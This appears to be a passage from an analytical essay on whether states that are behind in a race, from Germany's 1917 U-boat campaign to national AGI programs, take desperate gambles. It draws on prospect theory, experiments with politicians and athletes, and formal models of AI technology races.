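Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Germany had tried this in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times after American protests.

By the end of 1916 the German army still held parts of France and Belgium, but its enemies had more people, money and industry, and a British naval blockade was causing severe food shortages. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) collects the memoirs of several leaders involved and the findings of a 1920 parliamentary inquiry. General Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Hindenburg, recalled that "if the war lasted our defeat seemed inevitable." The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, agreed that the army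 could not win on land.

Britain offered Germany harsh terms. On December 12 Germany and its allies proposed peace talks without naming conditions, and six days later President Wilson asked both sides to state theirs. Lloyd George, Britain's new prime minister, replied on December 19 by demanding full restitution, reparations and "effectual guarantees", by which he mainly meant destroying the power of Prussia's military caste. According to Goemans and Fey, British leaders knew that Germany's rulers could not accept this. On December 28 the Cabinet also learned that Germany would probably resume unrestricted submarine attacks from March. But the head of the British army was confident of eventual victory, though not in 1917, and the government did not soften its terms.

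On December 22, Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of Germany's naval staff, sent Hindenburg a forecast that submarine warfare would make Britain ask for peace before August. He calculated that Britain relied on 10.75 million tons of shipping for its supplies. Submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months, and fear would keep away two fifths of neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would lose 39% of its seaborne trade just after a poor world harvest. Holtzendorff expected a break with the United States but thought a shortage of ships would keep all but a few American troops out of Europe until it was too late. He called the campaign the only way to win the war and said this was probably Germany's last opportunity.

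On January 8 the military leaders agreed to go ahead with the submarine campaign, and to have the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, replaced if he resisted. Hindenburg told them that he expected war with America and, according to an editors' note to Holtzendorff's memorandum, that "the situation cannot get any worse." The next day, in a meeting of about half an hour at army headquarters in Pless, Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser that nobody could prove that the campaign would succeed or that it would fail. He gave more weight than the generals did to the help America could give the enemy, but he would not advise the Kaiser to overrule them.

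The campaign began on February 1 and the United States declared war on April 6. Sinkings almost exactly matched the navy's forecast, averaging 629,862 tons a month over the first four months, according to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*. Yet Britain did not ask for peace. It plowed up grassland, mixed other grains into its wheat flour, gave food cargoes priority and, from the summer, sent merchant ships across the Atlantic in escorted convoys, which lost only 393 of 95,000 ships. About 225,000 American soldiers had reached France by the end of 1917, and by the following summer they were arriving at a rate of 10,000 a day. Germany gambled again in the spring of 1918 with offensives that used up its best troops. By November it had lost the war and the Kaiser had abdicated.

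Germany might have done better by waiting. In March 1917, weeks after the campaign began, revolution overthrew the Russian Tsar, and Russia later left the war. Ludendorff wrote that knowing such a collapse was likely would have changed his whole view of the situation. In Goemans and Fey's model, a leader picks a gamble once and nothing else happens. In reality, a gamble can also undo the benefit of a lucky event that was already coming, which gives a losing state a reason to delay.

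### Did Germany's leaders think they were gambling?

Goemans and Fey base their case on the German elite's fear of an "insufficient peace". Germany's rulers had refused to share power with the working class and hoped to reward it with conquered land and war indemnities. They thought that a peace without gains, followed by higher taxes, would bring down the monarchy. Britain's leaders could reward workers with political reform, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. The result of the war therefore mattered more to the survival of Germany's rulers than to that of Britain's, and the model predicts no settlement under this condition.

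The navy's reasoning also fits. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they replied by asking what position he expected to be in by autumn if Germany had not used its submarines. That reply only makes sense if not using them was already about as bad as using them and failing.

Herwig argues instead that Holtzendorff persuaded leaders with statistics. Holtzendorff had recruited bankers, grain merchants and professors to help make his case, and even opponents of the campaign argued about his figures. At Pless the chancellor described the submarines as Germany's last card but called their chances "downright favorable". The majority of the 1920 inquiry likewise attributed the decision to a belief in certain and quick success. Leaders who really believed this were not gambling for resurrection, because they mistook a bad bet for a good one.

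Ludendorff was less confident. He wrote that he had not taken the navy's estimates literally and had hoped for a decisive effect within twelve months instead of five. The confidence may also have come partly from desperation, since officials who thought they had no alternative had little reason to look for bad news. The inquiry found that most of the experts the navy consulted were known supporters of the campaign, and that an army press chief had stopped a former attaché in Washington from telling journalists how large America's resources were.

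The model fits Germany's leaders less well as individuals than as a class. They were protecting a political order, and the most important of them had little reason to fear for their own positions in the short run. Hindenburg and Ludendorff were the most trusted men in Germany, and in October 1916 the Reichstag, the German parliament, had promised to support unrestricted submarine warfare whenever they asked for it. Bethmann Hollweg risked losing his job only if he opposed the campaign. He later denied he had stayed silent to save himself and said his resignation would have changed nothing.

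Hidden information mattered too, although Goemans and Fey's explanation doesn't depend on it. According to the inquiry, the Reichstag did not know how poor the army's prospects on land were, what German officials had reported about America's resources, or that Germany had encouraged Wilson to propose peace. The inquiry raised the possibility that a better-informed Reichstag would have backed a compromise. If so, Downs and Rocke's explanation also applies.

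Goemans and Fey consider two rival explanations. One is that Germany wanted to signal its resolve, which they reject because Germany had already launched similar campaigns twice, so Britain would have learned little from a third. The other is a commitment problem between the two sides, in which Germany needed a big victory because it didn't trust its enemies to respect a compromise. They reply that Germany's demands were mostly economic and that it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions. The inquiry's evidence makes this reply less convincing. Germany's conditions included guarantees from Belgium or, failing those, the annexation of the fortress city of Liège. Two days before the decision at Pless, the army command also had a pledge to restore Belgium removed from a message to Washington. Fear of another war could therefore have been part of Germany's motive.

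It is also unclear how bad Germany's alternative was. The inquiry's majority thought peace talks had been possible, partly because Britain was short of dollars and the Federal Reserve had discouraged American banks from buying more British securities. One of the seven members dissented and accused the others of arranging the facts to suit their conclusions. Even if talks had begun, they might not have produced a peace that Germany's rulers could survive.

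### How leaders lose office

Goemans's earlier argument about mixed regimes, in *War and Punishment*, depends on what a leader expects after a modest defeat. The leader of a democracy can appease the public by withdrawing from a war that is going badly. A dictator can also withdraw, and has reason to do so before domestic enemies become strong enough to attempt an overthrow. Both could lose more by fighting on. The rulers of a mixed regime shut much of the population out of power but can't suppress it completely. They expect severe punishment even for a modest defeat, so a worse defeat would add little to their punishment. Imperial Germany, which had an elected parliament but left most power with the Kaiser, the army and the nobility, is the obvious example.

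Goemans and Fey's formula instead suggests that leaders who answer to more people should have stronger reasons to gamble when losing, and that would seem to include democratic leaders. With a selectorate of 200 people, the even gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 raises the leader's chance of survival from 8% to 46%, but with 20 people it raises it only from 33% to 38%. Goemans and Fey mention this possibility but leave it to later research. The formula probably overstates the effect of size, because it treats every supporter's decision as independent. Real voters hear the same news and change their minds together, so a million of them may behave more like a few hundred independent voters.

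The formula also treats every way of losing office as equally bad. In *Which Way Out*, Goemans (2008) found that only about 8% of leaders who left office through regular procedures, such as elections, later suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly, for example through a coup. A prime minister who expects to lose an election therefore has much less reason to risk a national disaster than a ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed.

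Goemans also found that international conflict barely changes a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly changes the risk of irregular removal. He argues that defeat makes coups more likely, in part because officers who performed badly may seize power to save their own careers. His results suggest that only leaders who fear irregular removal have an incentive to use war to save themselves. In an extreme case, Idi Amin of Uganda sent soldiers into Tanzania in 1978 in pursuit of mutineers from his own army. Contemporaries thought his main purpose was to deal with the threat from his military.

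Voters often care about things other than victory in war. Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush both lost elections soon after winning wars. Goemans also cites his work with Giacomo Chiozza, which found that victory does not significantly lengthen leaders' time in office. This is a problem for any theory in which success keeps a leader in power. Valenzuela Correa and Smith do link democratic leaders' risk of removal to the disputes they start, so the matter isn't settled, but the evidence for a strong electoral incentive to gamble is weak.

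### From wars to AI programs

A leader has this kind of reason to gamble on AGI only if being behind in AI threatens the leader's job. The example with *n* = 200 assumed that support for the leader depends entirely on the outcome in AI, so the worst outcome would leave the leader with no supporters. Suppose instead that the outcome moves each person's probability of supporting the leader only between 45% and 55%. A certain outcome of 0.4 then gives a 44.4% chance of survival and the gamble between 0.2 and 0.6 gives 44.6%, so the leader has almost no incentive to gamble.

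This second version probably describes present politics better. Nearly every head of government runs a country that trails in AI, and it is hard to name one who lost office for that reason. Voters are more concerned with prices, jobs and hospitals. They might care much more about AI if it caused mass unemployment or if a foreign power used it to coerce their country, but by then it could be too late to start a program.

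Military officers may care about falling behind in AI sooner than voters do. A ruler who depends on the army could face a coup if generals concluded that the government had let a rival gain a decisive military advantage, and Goemans's figures suggest that such a ruler would have a lot to fear. So the personal incentive to gamble on AGI may be strongest in regimes where the military chooses or removes leaders. Few of those regimes could afford a serious AGI program, though, so most would need a cheaper gamble.

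Timing is a further difficulty, because a leader who expects to lose office next year gains nothing from an AI program that succeeds in five years. Holtzendorff promised results within five months, but Leicht's estimate of what frontier models would cost a group of allies covered four years, and a program that started from behind could easily take longer.

One answer is that a leader can benefit from the announcement itself. Hindenburg wrote that the "alluring prospects" of the submarine campaign had strengthened the resolve of the army and the nation. A national AGI program could likewise make a struggling government look bold as soon as it was announced. But a leader who only wants that effect doesn't need to fund a program that might win. A new data center, a modest national model and a confident speech would be enough, and the country could join a coalition later. Grand announcements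 with small budgets are therefore poor evidence of gambling for resurrection.

Another reply is that some rulers expect to stay in power for decades and can wait for the result. But these rulers are mostly safe already, and on the S-shaped curve safe leaders avoid risk. The theory needs a leader who is in serious danger yet likely to last until the program finishes. Such leaders exist, especially where the danger is a slow loss of support within the elite, but there can't be many of them.

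Failure is also easier to disguise in AI than in war. Ministers can claim that the models and data centers a failed program leaves behind were what they wanted all along. If the failure becomes obvious only after ten years, a successor may have to explain it. Leaders are therefore more tempted to start a bad program. But a leader who takes the credit now and leaves the losses to others would do so even from a secure position.

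Downs and Rocke's explanation may fit the later stages of a program better than its launch. Suppose a president promises AGI, spends heavily and then learns from advisers that the program will almost certainly fail. Canceling it would mean publicly admitting failure, while funding it for another year would preserve a small chance of success. A legislature would have trouble intervening, because much of the work would be secret and most of the people able to tell a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance might work for the program. A new president who hadn't promised AGI could cancel it with much less blame. If failing national programs tend to end soon after a change of leader, that would be fairly good evidence that fear of blame had kept them going.

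Leaders will also judge a coalition's offer by how it affects them personally. Lloyd George's terms were unacceptable partly because they were aimed at Germany's rulers. An AGI coalition that insisted on inspecting military data centers, or on giving citizens uncensored access to its AI, might similarly threaten an autocrat, however generous the country's share was. An elected leader's personal interests could easily favor joining. Cheap access to the coalition's models could improve hospitals and tax offices before the next election, while a national program would still need money.

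## Do people and officials take bigger risks when they are behind?

Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk for its own sake. According to prospect theory, a leader who is cautious when things are going well can still be reckless when they are going badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, which often differs from how they should. A leader who chose this way might gamble on AGI even with no threshold to reach and no risk of losing office.

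In prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, often what they already have or what they expected to get. An employee who expected a $10,000 bonus and receives $4,000 may feel $6,000 poorer, although the money is a gain. A government that expected to be a leading AI power could likewise see a small coalition share as a loss.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how strongly people react to gains, losses and probabilities. They asked 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford to choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts of money. The students showed loss aversion, meaning losses bothered them more than equal gains pleased them. The typical student would accept a 50-50 bet that could lose $50 only if it could also win about $101.

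The students also took risks to avoid losses. The typical student considered a 95% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $84, and so would have gambled to avoid a certain loss of $90. One reason is that each dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before, so losing $100 isn't much worse than losing $90. But the typical student valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78, and so would have taken a certain $80 instead.

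Small chances of winning were an exception to this caution. The typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its average return of $5, and so would have turned down a certain $10 to get it. The AGI choice is similar, between a small chance of a large gain and a smaller but certain one.

Tversky and Kahneman paid the students a flat fee, so their pay didn't depend on their answers. But they also describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even at these stakes, the students priced a 5% chance of winning at three times its average payout, though they were naming selling prices, which tend to be high. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results replicated, though some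 effects were weaker.

### What the theory predicts for a state behind

Tversky and Kahneman summarized their results in two formulas. The first gives the value of a gain or loss *x*, measured from the reference point:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for a loss

The exponent makes each extra unit matter slightly less, and 2.25 is the strength of loss aversion. The second formula turns a probability *p* into the weight that people give it:

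*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ describes how people weight probabilities, and a value of 1 would mean they weight them correctly. It is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, people give a 5% chance of a gain a weight of about 13%.

In the earlier example, a state chooses between a certain coalition share of 0.10 and a free solo program with a 5% chance of the whole prize. A risk-neutral state would value the share twice as much, but under prospect theory a state whose reference point is zero values the two almost equally. The share has a value of 0.10^0.88, or 0.132. The solo program has a value of 0.132 × 1, because the theory gives a 5% chance a weight of 0.132.

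Now suppose the state had expected half the prize. The share is then a certain loss of 0.40, with a value of −1.00. The program offers a small chance of gaining 0.50 and a large chance of losing 0.50, with a combined value of −0.97. So the gamble comes out slightly ahead. Other reference points give different answers:

| What the state expected | Value of the certain share | Value of the solo program | Better option |
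|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Tie |
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.13 | Share |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.36 | Share |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.97 | Program |
| 1 | −2.05 | −1.91 | Program |

A state that expected 0.20 of the prize is disappointed with 0.10 but accepts it, because its loss would be almost twice as large if it tried a program that failed. A state that expected the whole prize loses 0.90 by accepting, so failure would be hardly any worse. With these parameters, a state gambles only if it expected more than about 0.37. Very few states behind in AI could have expected that much, and those that did are probably close to the leader.

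This is a much weaker incentive than the threshold argument provides, since a state below its threshold would take any chance at all.

The gamble's narrow advantage at a reference point of 0.50 also disappears easily. If the program costs 0.02, as in our first example, its value falls from −0.97 to −1.01, slightly worse than the share. If the state distorts probabilities only half as much as the students did, the value is −1.05, and with no distortion it is −1.13. Because the program's average return is only half the share, risk-seeking over losses leads the state to gamble only if it also overrates its chance of winning.

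When the reference point is zero, the certain share that would be as good as the long shot also depends on the parameters. It is almost exactly 0.10 with the standard ones. It rises to 0.11 if γ is 0.56, an estimate by Camerer and Ho that Tversky and Kahneman describe as quite close to their own. It is 0.13 if the exponent is 1 and 0.08 if the exponent is 0.8. Halving the distortion of probabilities lowers it to about 0.065. A coalition that offers 0.10 therefore can't tell from these figures whether a 5% gamble will tempt the state.

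The prediction is clearer when the coalition might fail. In our first example, where the coalition had a 40% chance of success and the solo program cost 0.02, joining was slightly better on average. Under prospect theory, going solo is better, with a value of about 0.068 measured from zero, compared with about 0.049 for joining. This is because people overweight a 5% chance but slightly underweight a 40% chance. Much of the coalition share's appeal therefore depends on its being guaranteed, and if members don't quite believe the promise, it could lose more value than the fall in its average payoff.

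These findings are weak evidence about states with a tiny chance of winning. Tversky and Kahneman's formula fits probabilities between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The appeal of a prize might also grow more slowly than its size. The typical student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, but a 1% chance of $400 at only $12.

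### Do officials choose like students?

Politicians might be better than students at judging risks, since it is part of their job. To test this, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel several standard decision problems. One was the "Asian disease" problem, which usually describes an outbreak that threatens 600 lives. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Half the participants read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so the safe program meant 400 certain deaths.

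The wording made a large difference. The *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* report that 41% of the 154 legislators chose the risky program when the question described the outcomes as lives saved, and 80% when it described them as deaths. Among 1,557 ordinary citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada. In Israel it was smaller (53% and 69%) and could easily be due to chance, since the sample had only 29 legislators.

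These politicians were at least as susceptible to a loss frame as the public. But both programs save 200 people on average, so choosing the risky one doesn't lower the expected number saved. The experiment shows that politicians accept more variance when they think about losses, but not that they would give up half of their average return to get it.

Sheffer and colleagues also asked about a government loan program that had cost $500 million and fallen short of its target by either $50 million or $200 million. Officials wanted another $100 million and predicted that it would recover everything. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens. This suggests that a legislature might keep funding a failing AGI program, but the size of the earlier loss made no significant difference (support was 86% after the small shortfall and 81% after the large one), so the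 politicians may have believed the officials' forecast. An upcoming election did not significantly change their answers either.

Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament with decisions about real money and hypothetical political choices. The politicians departed from standard economic theory in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people. In particular, they distorted probabilities less than students did, as Vis and Stolwijk (2022) explain in *In "A League of Their Own?"*. This difference matters a lot for a long-shot AGI program, because the case for gambling on one depended on people distorting probabilities. *How politicians make decisions under risk*, an experiment that compared politicians with students, likewise found that the politicians were less cautious about gains and less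 reckless about losses.

Linde and Vis also found that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. A minister could therefore see a coalition share as a gain because it was popular, even if AI specialists thought it humiliating.

Vis and Stolwijk review the wider evidence on whether experience changes how leaders make decisions. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor surveyed 18 behavioral traits that could affect political decisions and found evidence of differences between experienced and inexperienced people for only six. Joshua Kertzer combined many experiments that gave elites and the public the same test, and found that the effects usually did not differ significantly in size or direction between the two groups. Vis and Stolwijk also compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and found mostly similar judgments, although the politicians made some errors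 less often.

However, officials may be more willing to take risks to begin with. In surveys described by Wagner (2017), 175 members of the German parliament and 106 ministry officials were more willing to take risks than the German public. That would make them more willing to gamble whether or not Germany was behind, so the surveys are evidence about who goes into government, not about how losing affects them.

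### Choosing the reference point afterward

Political scientists have used prospect theory to explain foreign policy since the early 1990s. Jack Levy pointed out that people get used to gains faster than to losses. If one country takes territory from another, both may soon think of it as their own and take large risks to keep or regain it. In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), Rose McDermott applied the theory to President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Tehran in April 1980. The hostages had been captive for more than five months, negotiations had stalled and Carter was losing popularity in an election year. He approved a complicated raid that failed in the Iranian desert, where eight American servicemen died.

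Jeffrey Taliaferro argues more broadly in *Balancing Risks* (2004) that great powers intervene in distant regions, and persist when the intervention is failing, largely because their leaders want to avoid losing power or prestige. The leaders measure these losses against a position they have come to expect, which may be better than their current one.

If these ideas apply to AI, a country's history could matter as much as its present rank. A country that used to lead in computing might compare itself to that lead for years and see a 10% share as a defeat, while a country with the same capabilities that had never led might be delighted with 10%.

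An analyst can often find a reference point that fits whatever a government did. Carter may have compared his situation with the time before the crisis, in which case he was facing a loss and took a risk. If he had called off the raid, the analyst could have said that he compared it with the present, when the hostages were at least alive, and was protecting what he had. The table above has the same weakness, because an analyst can say afterwards that a state expected 0.50 if it rejected the share, or 0.10 or 0.20 if it accepted.

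Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available", although researchers had learned some of the rules that people follow. Vieider and Vis (2019), in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making*, criticize political applications for using only the convenient parts of the theory and for rationalizing decisions after the fact. Research on sport has a similar problem. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, list studies that use par in golf, round-number marathon times, personal bests in chess and the opponent's score as reference points, and accept that the choice is often arbitrary.

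Experimenters avoid the problem by setting the frame themselves, as Sheffer and colleagues did. A study of governments could try something similar by fixing the reference point before looking at the decision. For AI, it might use the market share that a finance ministry assumed in its forecasts, or the expectations that officials shared with each other in private. Public targets are less useful, because a government that hopes for a better offer has an incentive to say it expected more than it did.

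### What trailing competitors do

Contests avoid some of these problems because researchers can observe who is behind. Investment funds are a common example. New money tends to go to the best performers, so a manager who is behind in June may want to take more risk in the second half of the year. Brown, Harlow and Starks studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that the midyear losers increased their volatility more than the winners did. Chevalier and Ellison found a similar pattern. But in 2001 Jeffrey Busse reported that the effect disappeared when he measured volatility with daily returns instead of monthly ones.

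Even if the effect is real, it may not come from the psychology of losing. Fund managers who are behind may take bigger risks because the money is their clients', much as the owners of an insolvent thrift risked the insurer's money.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied weightlifters, who risk their own results. The study covers 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each lifter has three attempts at each of two lifts and announces the weight before each attempt. Only the best successful attempt at each lift counts, so announcing a heavier weight offers a better score but a higher chance of getting nothing from the attempt. The data include both the weights attempted and the results, and the researchers could compare the same athlete at different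 ranks.

The athletes took more risk when they were slightly behind. Moving from first to sixth place raised the announced weight by 1.8 kg, about half of the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Further down the ranking, the extra risk shrank, and lifters below 17th place did not take significantly more risk than the leader.

Genakos and Pagliero suggest that the lowest-ranked lifters take fewer risks because they have little chance of catching up. Most of the rewards go to the top three, and someone in 20th place won't win a medal by adding 2 kg. If states behave the same way, those slightly behind should gamble more than those far behind. The threshold argument predicts that even a state far behind will gamble if it would otherwise lose something essential. But a lifter loses nothing essential by finishing 20th, so we can't infer from weightlifting how a state in danger of losing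 its sovereignty would behave.

Nishihata and Otani examined a much larger set of amateur bench-press competitions and found a more mixed pattern. Although there was no prize money, lifters took more risk by attempting heavier weights both when a rival was close above them in the rankings and when one was close below. Those defending their place were slightly more likely to succeed, while those trying to overtake someone were less likely to.

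Evidence from team sports is also mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite a study by Grund and Gürtler in which losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. But *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments*, a study of professional teams in two-stage contests, did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts for the team behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, review earlier tournament experiments and conclude that people often take more risk when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes more of the reward. Seeing others do better may also increase risk-taking. In an experiment by Schwerter, described by Nishihata and Otani, people took more risk after learning that a peer had earned more, although the peer's earnings were fixed in advance and the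 two weren't competing.

Another experiment they cite, by Nieken and Sliwka, found that players' choices depended on whether their gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When gambles do, a leader can protect its lead by copying the follower's gamble. In AI, a trailing state could bet on a new way of training models, and the leader could try it too. If the method works, both improve and the leader stays ahead. A trailing state would do better to bet on something the leader can't or won't copy.

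### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the idea in a game about AI. They recruited people online, paired them, and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player who went further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

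Players also earned points in each round:

| | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their points from the race. The risk depended on how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different groups. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk of a setback.

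Of 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected a 90% maximum risk to make people safer than a 60% maximum, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles before the race, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe, but it didn't. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing the early results. That group chose Unsafe significantly more often in a direct comparison, but the difference was no longer significant in analyses that included other factors.

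The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which means the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Copying an Unsafe opponent could be sensible. With a 90% maximum risk and nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 points, while a player who matched the opponent would earn 6.8 on average, after allowing for setbacks. If both always chose Safe, each would earn 59 points.

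The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The *p*-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. If position had no effect, a result at least this large would appear about 5% of the time. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first-round choice, the effect was slightly smaller and the *p*-value rose to 0.113.

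Both estimates apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with leaders more inclined to choose Unsafe again. In simpler versions that assumed a single effect of position, the leader was also slightly, but not significantly, more likely to choose Unsafe. One possible reason is that Unsafe players move faster, so people who like choosing Unsafe tend to end up in front. This could hide a real effect of falling behind, but the experiment can't separate the two. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal.

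They also simulated a population of players using four simple strategies, including two that copy the opponent's last move. The simulation reproduced the gap between the 10% group and the others. But it fitted best when successful strategies had only a slight tendency to spread, so it only modestly supports the idea that the race's incentives produced the behavior.

People who chose Unsafe when behind may also have been collecting points rather than trying to win. Unsafe always earned more points in the current round, and a loser could not suffer a setback, so even someone with no hope of catching up should have chosen it. To test gambling for resurrection more directly, an experiment could let the trailing player leave the race for a small guaranteed payment. If people who were far behind refused payments larger than their average winnings from continuing, while people who were level accepted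 them, that would be much better evidence that being behind makes people gamble.

### From individuals to governments

Few of the people in these studies had to persuade anyone else before taking a risk. A government deciding whether to join an AGI coalition would hear from several ministries, which may have different reference points. A defense ministry that compares its country with the leader would see a 10% share as a loss, while a finance ministry that compares it with next year's budget would see an enormous gain. Each legislator in Sheffer and colleagues' study read only one description of the problem. A cabinet would probably hear the offer described both as a loss and as a gain, and a minister who noticed that it was the same offer might be less influenced by either description.

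Organizations can also restrain people who want to gamble. Individuals in laboratory experiments take more risk when facing losses, but Ben-David and colleagues found that troubled commercial banks mostly cut their risks. Banks answer to regulators and creditors, and governments face similar checks from parliaments, courts and lenders. These checks don't always work. Germany's chancellor had serious doubts about submarine warfare in January 1917, but the campaign went ahead.

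Tversky and Kahneman's students knew that their chance was 5%, but nobody can calculate a country's chance of building AGI first. People generally prefer known odds to unknown ones, which should make a solo program less attractive. However, Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people preferred betting on uncertain events in their own field of expertise to betting on chance devices with matched odds. A country with a strong AI research community might therefore trust its own program too much. The scientists advising its leaders on the odds would know the subject well and would also be running the program.

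## What do models of technology races predict for the state behind?

Formal models of technology races assume that each state picks whatever gives it the best average payoff. They leave out ministers' careers, cabinet arguments and the psychology of losing, so if a state that is behind takes a reckless risk in these models, its position in the race must be the reason. The main models agree that a hostile state close behind is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a state far behind would gamble at all.

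In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give each team a capability and let it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster. Enmity, or how bad a team considers a rival's victory, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose the lowest safety levels. If they know everyone's, the strongest team always wins, but it has to choose a safety level low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. The closer the runner-up is, the lower that level must be. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead, enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.55, which is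 worth more to it than the 0.4 it would get from letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety level to 0.5, where both options are worth 0.25 to the runner-up.

In later work, victory is modeled as a matter of chance. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

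### A capable rival cuts corners and a weak one waits

Teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model choose only once, so they can't wait for safer technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose again in every period. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of each period. It can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can win without risk, which gives both sides a reason to wait.

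The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity. A disaster gives both states −1. Enmity is always below 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the state behind acts, and that an attempt by the state behind carries this risk, along with a 9% chance of winning and an 80% chance of changing nothing. Let *e* be how bad an ordinary defeat is for the state behind, on a scale where a disaster is 1. The attempt avoids an ordinary defeat 20% of the time, which is worth 0.20*e*, and its expected harm from disaster is 0.11. The state should therefore try if *e* is greater than 0.55.

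A state with an enmity of 0.3 therefore waits, as does almost any state with poor technology. If the attempt had only a 1% chance of winning and the same 11% chance of disaster, a state would gamble only if its enmity exceeded 0.92. In the full model too, a state behind gambles only if its enmity and the performance of its inferior technology are both high enough, though more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

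Suppose the state behind catches up to the leader's second level of knowledge. It can then achieve the same performance with a version one step below its limit, which in the illustration lowers the risk of disaster from 11% to 1%. A very hostile state that was cutting corners can now compete much more safely, so the danger to both countries falls. But if the state had been waiting because it was only moderately hostile or its technology was too weak, it now starts to deploy, and the danger rises.

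Stafford and colleagues compare a technology race to a footrace. Runners who are level don't want to risk disqualification, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind may be able to win only by cheating. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, but think Russia might.

In the basic version of the model, only the gap between the first and second levels matters, so a "distant" state is one whose existing technology is unlikely to win. In an extension where even the third level is risky, a large gap is the most dangerous situation if the state behind is hostile and has fairly effective technology. Otherwise, it is the safest.

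Enmity has the same effect here as the sovereignty threshold had in the earlier arithmetic. As *e* approaches 1, losing becomes as bad as a disaster, and the state in the single-attempt example would then accept any gamble with a positive chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues exclude this case by assumption because they want to study rivals who would both rather lose than see a shared catastrophe. A government that expected defeat to end its country's independence might not have that preference.

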